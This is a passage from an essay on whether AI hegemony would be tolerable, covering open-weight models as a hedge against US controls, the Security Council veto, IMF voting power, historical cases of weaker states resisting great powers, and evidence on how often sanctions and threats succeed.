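The first of these depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. No government can switch off a copy on another country's computers. The best such models are Chinese, and they are much cheaper to use. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens, or short pieces of text, when Fable 5 cost $50, according to Gordon (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced a more capable model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. British and American government testers compared it with the leading closed models on 41 software vulnerabilities. The best closed models ran code of their choice on the target about 20 times, while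 Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading closed models. The tests measured skill at attack, but defenders need much the same skill to find flaws before attackers do.

The hedge is good enough for much ordinary work, including most routine cyber defence, but inadequate against the most capable attackers. It also has political limits. China could keep its next models closed, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so chip controls still affect a small state that wants to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and have enough computing power to run them, rather than rely on a hosted service that someone else could close.

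They also want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of continued access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. If Washington accepted such terms and an independent body could enforce them, they would reduce domination more than another national supercomputer, because they would limit Washington's power to restrict access. Allies have reason to doubt unenforced promises. Europe built the Galileo satellite system despite decades of American assurances about GPS.

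### A chokepoint is only as strong as the alternatives are weak

The question about exit has the most varied answers of the five. A company can move a program from one AI model to another in days or weeks if it accepts a weaker model. China has spent years replacing foreign chips and has not finished. No middle power can replace all frontier AI technology.

The choices affected have included Britain's telephone network, Dutch exports and the Emirates' relations with China. These are matters of trade, alliances and national defence, which fall within the basic liberties of states. Unlike Soviet power, however, this power does not extend to a state's form of government. American law gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over exports, and the June letter suggests that officials will act first where the law is unclear and leave others to object. A court might still stop them.

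Cutting off foreign access to AI models can be expensive for the United States. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. This dependence makes another worldwide ban unattractive, but it gives much less protection to Portugal or Kenya alone. An American developer could lose either market with little effect on its revenue, though the cutoff might scare customers elsewhere.

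More governments have counter-power than have used it. China won concessions with rare earths because it was prepared to stop American factories. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also control supplies that American AI cannot do without, and together they could do more damage than China did. But all three rely on American protection, and the Netherlands has so far used its chokepoint against China, largely at Washington's request.

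## Great-power vetoes

The veto held by permanent members of the UN Security Council is a different sort of power from the dollar and the nuclear umbrella, though people who think most states already live under unchecked power tend to list them together. A veto only stops the Council from acting, whereas a government that controls a chokepoint can take something away from another state. The veto therefore supports the first premise of their argument in a different way.

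### How the veto works

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces, procedural decisions need nine votes, and all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. One resolution passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favour, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*.

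The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise war, but no permanent member can order either on its own. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring a voter's power to prevent action separately from its power to initiate action. Suppose every member of the Council votes yes or no. A resolution passes if all five permanent members and at least four elected ones vote yes, which happens in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes. France could defeat the resolution in all 848 by changing its vote, so its power to prevent is 1, the maximum. The resolution fails in the other 31,920 combinations, and France could make it pass by changing its vote in only 848 of them, so its power to initiate is about 0.027. For an elected member such as Denmark, the two figures are about 0.099 and 0.003.

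### The American share of IMF votes

The United States has a similar blocking power in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend mainly on each country's financial contribution, or quota. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* notes that major ones may need 70 or 85 percent. The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, so the other 190 members cannot reach 85 percent without it. The members of the European Union, with about a quarter of the votes, could also block an 85 percent decision if they voted together.

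A high voting threshold helps a large member block decisions but limits its power to pass them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports Dennis Leech's finding that American voting power in the IMF is much greater than the country's share of votes suggests. Voting power here means how often a member's vote would decide the outcome, and the American figure falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85 percent, the United States can block almost any decision but needs the support of nearly every other member to pass one.

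Changes to the quotas need 85 percent of the votes, so no one can remove the American veto without American consent. In 2010 the members agreed to shift votes towards China and other growing economies. The US Congress took five years to approve the package, and the accompanying amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect the next real chance to change the shares to come in 2028, and report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

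Washington still cannot dictate the terms of a loan with its votes alone, so a borrower that fears American influence is worried about how many other members would vote with the United States.

### Blocking and interfering

A veto in the Security Council lets a state block the Council's decisions, but it does not by itself let that state dominate anyone. If Liechtenstein, which has no army, had a veto, it could frustrate the Council for years but could not blockade a port or freeze a bank account. The United States would still have its navy, the dollar and the leading AI companies if it lost its veto.

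Because of the veto, a permanent member that interferes in another country, or protects a client that does, knows that the Security Council cannot stop it. The Soviet Union vetoed resolutions on its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, records that in December 1989 France, Britain and the United States vetoed a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, ten of them together with China.

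Blocking can also be a way of interfering, but only with a state that needs something the Council alone can give. In January 1997 China vetoed a plan to send military observers to Guatemala, which was ending a long civil war and whose government had supported Taiwan. Ten days later, after talks with Guatemala, China let the mission go ahead. By making UN help depend on Guatemala's foreign policy, China gained some control over that policy.

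A veto can also end an existing arrangement that lapses unless the Council renews it. In September 2026 the United States proposed extending the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. The draft won eleven votes, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), but Russia and China vetoed it and the panel's mandate ran out.

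### Nicaragua against the United States

In the 1980s the Reagan administration supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. American lawyers argued that the case belonged in the Security Council, if anywhere. The United States had a veto there, as History News Network points out. The judges ruled that November that they could hear the case, and the United States took no part in the rest of it.

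The International Court of Justice ruled on 27 June 1986. Its summary, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records that the judges voted twelve to three to reject the American claim to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours. By the same margin, they found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, attacking Nicaraguan territory and mining its harbours. The president had authorised the mining, and his government gave shipping no public warning. The judges found too little evidence that the United States had created the contras or controlled all their operations, but they ordered it to stop its unlawful acts and pay compensation.

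The court cannot enforce its judgments. Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. The United States vetoed a first resolution on 31 July, and on 18 October Ronald Reagan signed a law giving the contras more aid. Nicaragua then returned to the Council and invoked Article 94. India's representative thought this was perhaps the first time any government had invoked it, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and sixteenth meeting* (1986). The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, replied that his government's policies had "in no way changed". He said the United States had never consented to the case, and that 11 of the other 14 Council members did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

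Walters had a point about the other members, most of whom were asking the United States to obey a court whose jurisdiction they had avoided themselves. But the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946, with reservations, and under the court's statute the judges decide any dispute about the scope of that acceptance. Spain's representative made this argument on 28 October, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting. The same day, Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Arab Emirates put a draft resolution to the vote that called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment. The United States vetoed it. Eleven members voted for it and three abstained, the same numbers as in July, according to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*.

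Without the veto, eleven votes would have been enough to pass the draft, but passing it might not have helped Nicaragua. The draft called for compliance and asked the secretary-general to report on it. Forcing the United States to comply would have required sanctions or an army, and no coalition was going to supply them against a superpower. In November the General Assembly made the same demand by 94 votes to 3, and Washington ignored it. The American House of Representatives did more for Nicaragua in February 1988, when it rejected Reagan's request for further military aid to the contras. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which Washington had favoured in the 1990 election, dropped the claim for compensation.

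American power over Nicaragua came from money, weapons and ships. The case is useful evidence for the first premise because the veto prevented the Security Council, which had the legal authority to object, from doing so. Nicaragua had a court judgment and a large majority on its side, but the United States still answered only to its own Congress.

### Why the great powers have it

The veto's defenders say that it keeps the great powers in the UN and stops them from using the UN to start wars with one another. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without the United States. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the sponsoring powers argued that nobody could expect them to take on a duty to keep the peace because of decisions they had not agreed to. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that if they defeated the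 veto, they would also have to go home and say, "We tore up the Charter!", and then tore up his copy of the draft.

Some history supports the defence. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League in the 1930s, whereas no permanent member has left the UN. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so did not veto its recommendation of a military response. American troops under the UN flag were soon fighting a Soviet ally and then a Chinese army. A Council that regularly authorised force over a nuclear power's objection would be dangerous. It is harder to say how much of the peace between the great powers is due to the veto, since nuclear weapons would explain much of it anyway.

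Even if the defence is right, it covers only part of the veto. The danger of a great-power war is a much stronger reason to let Russia block an armed intervention against itself than to let it block a condemnation, a panel of experts or a country's application for membership. Yet the Soviet Union used 51 vetoes on membership applications alone. Several states at San Francisco unsuccessfully opposed extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes.

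The defence also explains why the veto exists, but it doesn't show that the veto is fair to other states. Smaller states accepted it because the alternative was no UN, and the great powers could present them with that choice only because they were already so powerful. Argentina told the General Assembly in 2022 that the veto was a privilege that undermined the equality of states. Governments in the global South have made this complaint part of wider demands for a new order.

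### What limits it

The oldest way round the veto is Uniting for Peace, a procedure the General Assembly created in 1950. When a veto blocks the Council from acting, any nine of its members can refer the matter to the Assembly. The referral counts as procedural, so no member can veto it. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including the use of force, by a two-thirds vote, but its recommendations are not binding.

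Two emergency sessions of the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1956 had very different results. After Britain and France vetoed a resolution on the attack on Egypt that they had planned with Israel, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal, and their troops were gone by Christmas. After the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on Hungary, the Assembly told it to withdraw too, but Soviet troops stayed for more than three decades. The main difference was that the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain, including by keeping it from borrowing from the IMF, and nobody could do the same to the Soviet Union.

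Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same matter. The state that cast the veto may speak first but need not explain itself, although Security Council Report found that up to March 2026 every such state had spoken. When the Assembly discussed the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, China's representative blamed the impasse on the United States for withdrawing from the 2015 nuclear agreement and striking Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debate could not revive the panel, but such debates make a veto more embarrassing for some governments.

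In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member among them. A separate voluntary code of conduct has the support of 130 UN members, including France and Britain. Other states want to revive the rule in Article 27 that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members often obeyed this rule until 1951 but have hardly ever done so since 1960. Even if obeyed, it might not have helped Nicaragua in October 1986, because it does not mention decisions under Article 94. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

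These efforts have not made vetoes rare. Permanent members cast 36 between 1990 and 2014 and 47 in the ten years after that. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 up to 7 April 2026, and three more followed in September and October, which gives these minimum totals:

| Permanent member | Vetoes from 1946 to October 2026 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 44 |
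| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

The figures leave out what diplomats call the "pocket veto", in which the threat of a veto leads other members to weaken a draft or never present it.

### Five vetoes and one hegemon

A veto can only block action by the Security Council. It does not change a state's laws or form of government, though for a country under attack, losing the Council's help can matter more than either. A permanent member can use its veto at will. It needs no reasons, the one rule that might disqualify it from voting has fallen into disuse, and nobody can change the system without its agreement. The usual consequence is a few hours of criticism in the General Assembly. Britain and France seem to take that criticism more seriously than the other permanent members do, or else they have found that the United States will cast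 the vetoes they want.

Leaving the UN would not help a weaker state, which would still face the same powerful neighbours, but working outside the Security Council can. Dozens of governments have sent weapons to Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia without a Security Council resolution. In May 2023 the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set up a register of the damage Russia had caused, six months after the UN General Assembly recommended one.

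Weaker states also have some counter-power inside the Council. Any seven elected members can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight of the nine votes it needs. More often, weaker states benefit from rivalry among the permanent members. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara. Morocco annexed the territory in 1975, and its Sahrawi people have been waiting since 1991 for a promised referendum. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that a Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there then won only three votes, with eleven abstentions. The Sahrawis lost their peacekeepers, but the United States could not use the Council to settle the question against them.

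Another member's veto restrains a great power only when that power wants something from the Council. In 2003 France and Russia made clear that they would veto a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain invaded without a resolution. Outside the Council, the permanent members restrain one another with nuclear weapons, trade and the ability to arm each other's opponents. An AI hegemon that had overcome those restraints could leave the other four members' vetoes in place. Those vetoes would deny it only the Council's approval, and its own veto would still protect it from the Council's censure.

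## How weaker states have resisted or escaped stronger ones

Nicaragua won its case at the International Court of Justice and a large majority in the General Assembly, but neither made the United States stop. Philip Pettit is doubtful about relying on international agencies because the strongest states can ignore them or use them for their own purposes. He thinks weak states do better to band together, so that a strong state that wants to coerce one of them has to contend with the others too. If this works, or if weak states can resist in some other way, the power over them is at least partly checked.

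### Banding together

Arab oil exporters tried to resist stronger states in 1973 by restricting supply. On 17 October, eleven days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the exporters' ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 percent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. When Richard Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, the exporters also stopped shipments to the United States, and soon to the Netherlands.

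The price of oil had roughly quadrupled by January 1974. On 6 November 1973 the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation, and Japan did much the same two weeks later. The United States kept arming Israel, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal in January. Most of the Arab oil ministers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, although Israel still held nearly all the land they had demanded it give up.

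The same governments had tried an embargo during the 1967 war and given up within three months, because American oilfields had enough spare capacity to make up the shortage. By 1973 those oilfields had none, and the United States imported about a third of its oil. The coalition was no more united than in 1967, but the United States was more dependent on its oil.

Defiance also did the exporters little economic harm, because higher prices more than made up for lost sales. Poor importers such as India suffered badly. But the exporters ran a serious risk. British intelligence judged that December that the United States might seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the embargo dragged on. Using oil as a weapon also made it less effective, because rich importers responded by building up emergency stocks and drilling in Alaska and the North Sea. The share of the world's oil produced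 by OPEC, the exporters' organisation, fell from about half in 1973 to under a third in 1985. The embargo also raises a problem for republicans, because it put pressure on Dutch foreign policy and so showed that counter-power against one state can be power over another.

European governments also banded together in 1982, partly because of what the oil exporters had done. They wanted to buy Siberian gas to depend less on the Middle East, and in exchange the Soviet Union would buy $15 billion worth of European machinery and pipe, according to Riddle. After Poland's Communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign affiliates and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info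 Pack* (1982). An American diplomat told the oral history archive ADST that the extension followed a "huge and bloody internal administration debate".

Britain responded within days by invoking a 1980 law that protects British companies from foreign trade rules. In August the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, told the House of Lords that the embargo was "an unacceptable extension of American extra-territorial jurisdiction" (Hansard, 1982), and the European Community (1982) sent Washington a joint protest. More important, governments ordered companies to deliver. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to do so, and Britain ordered the engineering firm John Brown. Washington denied American oil and gas technology to the companies that shipped equipment. American business was losing orders too, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to lift the sanctions,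 as The Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe* recounts. Reagan lifted them on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied the same day that it had agreed to anything.

In December 2019 the United States threatened sanctions over another Russian gas pipeline, Nord Stream 2, and this time the pressure worked at once. The company laying the pipe said it would stop as soon as Donald Trump signed the bill. Germany declared that it "rejects such extraterritorial sanctions". E&E News' *It's déjà vu for U.S., Germany in struggle over pipeline* describes this as essentially Germany's reply in the 1980s. But Germany could not order a Swiss-based company to carry on, and Poland and the Baltic states wanted the pipeline stopped, so Europe had no common position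 to enforce. The penalty for a company that obeyed its own government had also changed, from losing American parts in 1982 to losing access to dollars. Russia finished the pipeline with its own ships in 2021, well over a year late, and Germany refused to license it when Russia was about to invade Ukraine.

### Britain gives way over Suez

In 1956 Britain was much stronger than most states that have to resist a great power, but it held out for only five weeks. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company that July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a plan agreed with Britain and France, and British and French forces began bombing Egypt two days later.

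The United States put pressure on Britain through the pound. Britain had promised to keep it at $2.80, so whenever investors sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves. It tried never to let those reserves fall below $2 billion, because it expected investors to take a lower figure as a sign that devaluation was near. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton 2001) describes how a slow loss of reserves turned into a speculative attack once the fighting started. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had counted on his American friends for help. George Humphrey, the US treasury secretary, replied that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

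A ceasefire on 6 November did not satisfy Humphrey, who wanted the troops out. Macmillan was due to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen very low. On 3 December the government promised to withdraw, and the same day Humphrey abruptly backed an IMF package of $1.3 billion, more than Macmillan's envoys had expected.

Speculators were already attacking the pound, so Humphrey only had to withhold help. This was more coercive because Britain could not go elsewhere. Macmillan had expected the IMF to lend modest sums almost as of right, but a larger loan depended on American support. France was fighting the same war under less financial pressure, since its currency was not convertible and speculators could do it little harm. But it could not go on without Britain, and afterwards it pressed ahead with its own nuclear bomb.

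Egypt was the weakest state in the 1956 Suez war. It lost the fighting but kept the canal, escaping Britain and France because the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed them. Suez was a defeat for a weaker state if one looks at Britain, which was weaker than the United States, but an Egyptian historian would reasonably count it as an escape.

### Small allies that said no

Iceland had about 220,000 people and no army when it won the last of its "Cod Wars" against Britain, over fishing rights off Iceland's coast, in 1976. Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone to 12 nautical miles in 1958, to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975, and each time Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers inside the new limit. Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets loose with a towed blade, and ships from the two sides rammed each other.

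Britain had first tried economic pressure. After Iceland made a smaller extension of its fishing limits in 1952, British ports shut out Icelandic fish. The Soviet Union bought the fish instead, and the ban ended in 1956. International law also favored Britain for a while. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not exclude British boats from the 50-mile zone on its own authority. Iceland ignored the judgment, as the United States would later ignore the court's judgment on Nicaragua.

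Britain could not overcome the leverage Iceland had from hosting the American base at Keflavík, which NATO used to track Soviet submarines. Icelandic ministers hinted that they might close the base and leave the alliance, and in February 1976 they broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. In June Britain accepted an agreement that allowed at most 24 of its trawlers a day into the disputed waters for six months, after which Iceland could keep them all out. Iceland's losses were some damaged ships and the life of one engineer. Several thousand people in British fishing ports lost their jobs. The last dispute took seven months, but the whole campaign took twenty-four years, and by then other countries were claiming 200-mile zones too.

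Unlike Iceland, which used its alliance membership as leverage, New Zealand was prepared to lose its own. In July 1984 David Lange's Labour Party won an election on a promise to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried them, so in February 1985 Lange turned away an old destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The United States stopped joint exercises, withheld intelligence and, in August 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but it did not restrict trade. New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987, and no American warship visited again until November 2016, when one came in compliance with the ban.

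The same New Zealand government gave way to France. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. A New Zealand court sentenced two of them to ten years in prison. France then obstructed some imports from New Zealand, whose farmers also relied on butter sales to the European Community, which France could oppose. In July 1986, after the UN secretary-general mediated, New Zealand sent the two agents to a French base on a Pacific atoll. France apologised, paid $7 million and promised not to oppose the butter sales. The agents were supposed to stay on the atoll for three years, but both were back in France by May 1988.

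Lange could defy the United States because New Zealand is far from any likely invader and could manage without American protection, but the country relied on European customers for its butter.

### Galileo

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a clear case of states building a substitute for something an ally controls. The US armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone may use for free. Until May 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and they can still deny it to a particular region. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object, but the European governments went ahead the following March.

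The Pentagon was worried that an enemy might use Galileo, and that jamming it would also jam the new military signal from GPS. In 2004 the Europeans made a concession, agreeing to arrange their signals so that American forces could jam Galileo without jamming the GPS signal. Private investors dropped out in 2007 and taxpayers had to replace them. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, seventeen years after the project was proposed. By then it had cost more than €10 billion.

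Galileo gives Europe independence from GPS for most purposes. When a fault put Galileo out of action for nearly a week in July 2019, receivers fell back on GPS, and they can now fall back on Galileo if GPS fails. But a substitute protects only those who control it. Britain helped to build Galileo but lost its guaranteed access to the encrypted service for governments after leaving the European Union.

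Satellite navigation did roughly the same things in 2016 as in 1999, which also gave Galileo's engineers an advantage that anyone building a substitute for American AI would lack. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling AI capability within a region, but only as one of several hedges.

### How often coercion succeeds

These episodes are famous, so they are a bad guide to the usual outcome. People remember Iceland because it was tiny and won. When a government drops a policy after a private word from an ambassador, there is little for anyone to remember. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes how political scientists once made the same mistake. They concluded that sanctions do not work, largely from studies of prominent cases such as Cuba, which had become prominent because the target held out.

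The economist Gary Hufbauer and several colleagues began the best-known attempt at a systematic count of sanctions in the 1980s. In Cato Unbound in 2014, Hufbauer reported 224 episodes since 1914. The researchers counted an episode as a success if the sanctioning state got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially to that. By this fairly generous standard, 76 episodes succeeded, or 34 percent.

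Success rates vary widely. Since 1970, sanctions seeking a modest change of policy have succeeded in 16 of 35 cases, and those meant to disrupt a military adventure in none of 10. Acting alone, the United States succeeded in 10 of 19 cases before 1970 but in only 11 of 54 after that. Sanctions worked 46 percent of the time when relations had been cordial and 18 percent when they had been hostile, because friends have more to lose from a quarrel. This gives allies reason to doubt that friendship will protect them from pressure.

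*The Sanctions Dud*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that the political scientist Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition's count of 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had settled the matter or the target had never conceded.

Larger collections have the same difficulty. The Global Sanctions Data Base holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and judges most outcomes by what the sanctioning governments announced. About 40 percent of its 455 human rights cases ended in total or partial success, 15 percent failed, a few ended in negotiated settlements, and the rest were still in force. Governments like to announce success, so these figures probably overstate how often sanctions worked. An earlier paper on the collection, *The global sanctions data base*, found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

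More seriously, counting only imposed sanctions leaves out targets that gave in before sanctions began. Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands and punishes every refusal. Forty targets yield to the threat, and fifteen of the remaining sixty yield after sanctions begin. Imposed sanctions have worked only a quarter of the time, but the strong state has got its way 55 times. In real cases, Felbermayr and colleagues report that imposed sanctions succeed around a quarter of the time, and that targets change their policies in over half of cases once researchers include threats. Hufbauer notes that threats alone stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes in the 1970s, so neither case would appear in a list of imposed sanctions.

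Even these figures include only explicit demands, usually public ones. Felbermayr and colleagues think that implicit threats may work even better. They also found that before the 1970s large states were, if anything, less likely to sanction much smaller ones, and that since the 1990s they have been more likely to. They suspect that small states used to give in when threatened, but can now trade elsewhere because the world economy is more open. If so, sanctions have become more common partly because weak states are less likely to give in to threats.

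Military threats have a poor record too. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, cites studies in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how they were counted. Nuclear weapons seem to add little. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones prevailed 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence higher, at 30 percent, but that still means most attempts failed.

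Strength may even make threats less effective. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, and a very strong state can always make further demands. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that weak states often resist because a reputation for yielding would harm them later. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after the United States and Britain had worked hard to reassure him. Eight years later, their air forces helped to overthrow him. Humphrey's task in 1956 was easier because he could deliver his side of the bargain the same afternoon.

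This does not make weak states free. Cuba has refused American demands for more than sixty years and has been poor for most of that time. But the figures suggest that most states are not helpless. A typical weak state can refuse some demands if it is willing to suffer the consequences.

### What each route needs

| Route | Where it worked | What it needs | Where it failed or was closed |
|---|---|---|---|
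| Leaving | France and NATO's command in 1966, New Zealand | Reasonable safety without the stronger state | South Korea, with North Korean artillery in range |
| Building a substitute | Galileo | Money, many years and a technology that changes slowly | INSTEX |
| Forming a coalition | The Siberian pipeline, and in part the oil embargo | A shared interest and members willing to bear the penalties | Nord Stream 2 |
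| Turning to a rival patron | Iceland's fish sales in the 1950s | A rival with the means and a motive to help | Cuba after the Soviet collapse |
| Using the stronger state's dependence | Keflavík, China's rare earths | Something the stronger state cannot quickly replace | The Arab embargo of 1967 |
| Using its domestic politics | The Siberian pipeline, the contras' funding in 1988 | People inside the stronger state who object and have a vote or a court to use | Sanctions that a president can impose and defend with a veto |

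States that escaped usually used more than one method. Iceland found a new buyer in the Soviet Union and then used NATO's need for its base as leverage, and the Europeans had the support of American companies in 1982. Slow methods are of little use in a fast crisis. Britain could have reduced its exposure to the dollar over ten years, but in 1956 it had only until 4 December to act.

Rival patrons probably matter most, and they need not be enemies of the stronger state. In *Cato Unbound*, the political scientist Bryan Early reports on nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. If even one other country greatly increased its trade with the target, the sanctions were 30 percent less likely to succeed that year. America's closest military allies were especially likely to increase their trade in this way, and Japan, Spain and Canada all traded with Cuba.

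Russia has done this on a larger scale by trading more with countries that did not sanction it. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) examines Russia's trade with many countries up to 2023, using a standard model that predicts trade from the size of two economies and the obstacles between them. It finds that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent relative to its trade with others. Trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than diversion from the sanctioning countries would explain, which suggests that trading with them had become easier and cheaper. The paper suggests this growth could have offset Russia's losses entirely, but urges caution about its estimates. IAI, a research institute in Rome, expects Western sanctions to succeed less often now that the United States and Europe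 coordinate them less.

This route requires a rival power, so AI hegemony would threaten it more directly than the others. Patrons can also fail or put their own interests first. When Soviet aid ended, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in a few years. Earlier, in October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev had agreed to remove Soviet missiles from the island without consulting Fidel Castro, who heard about it on the news.

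## The case that the present order is tolerable

People can get used to a power they cannot escape. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and Moscow put János Kádár in charge. He gradually allowed small private businesses and more travel to the West, and by the 1970s most Hungarians seem to have found life under his government bearable.

### Three meanings of "tolerable"

Calling an arrangement tolerable can mean that people put up with it, that removing it would do more harm than leaving it in place, or that the stronger party is morally permitted to maintain it. Hungarians put up with Soviet power and had good reason to think that another uprising would bring back the tanks, but neither fact gave Moscow a right to rule them. People submit out of fear, habit or despair as well as approval, and these can look much alike from outside. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that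 an arrangement is permissible only when fear, habit and despair can be ruled out as explanations.

The reply on behalf of AI hegemony needs "tolerable" in its moral sense. If its second premise means only that people put up with the present order, it follows only that they might put up with AI hegemony too. The difficulty of removing the present order doesn't help the reply much either. Abolishing the veto might wreck the UN, and replacing the dollar would take decades, but AI hegemony does not yet exist, so there is nothing to dismantle. Someone can think the present order is not worth removing and still oppose creating an AI hegemony.

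### Order in exchange for compliance

The political scientist David Lake supplies the best evidence that weaker states gain from American power. Most of his colleagues treat relations between states as anarchic, because no law gives one state authority over another. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) argues that authority can also come from an exchange. The dominant state provides order, meaning some security against violence, secure property and an expectation that others will keep their agreements. In return, weaker states obey the commands that this order requires and accept the dominant state's right to give them. They may accept this right only on some matters, and the hierarchy is deeper the more matters it covers. For example, a state might recognise an American right to forbid it an alliance with a rival, but no right to order it into a war.

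Lake measured American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000 with two indicators for security and two for economics:

| Indicator | How Lake calculates it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops in the country divided by its population | Panama |
| Independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies it does not share with the United States, counting the state itself as one; zero if it is not a US ally | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
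| Exchange rate | Four steps, from a floating currency to a currency board or adoption of the dollar | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the shares for the other four permanent members of the Security Council | Canada |

An American ally with no allies outside the American network scores 1 for independent alliances, and one with three such allies scores 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

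Lake reports four effects of hierarchy between states. Subordinate states spend a smaller share of their income on defence, and Lake had already concluded in 2007 that "subordination pays". They are more open to trade, especially with other states under the same protector. The dominant state is more likely to help them in a crisis, and they are more likely to follow it into its wars. In 2000, North America and Western Europe, where American hierarchy was deep, were the most peaceful of the eight regions he compared. Governments in South Asia and southern Africa, where it was shallow, still planned for war with their neighbours. But Southeast Asia had built a fairly peaceful order with little American hierarchy, and Lake calls the regional pattern a correlation.

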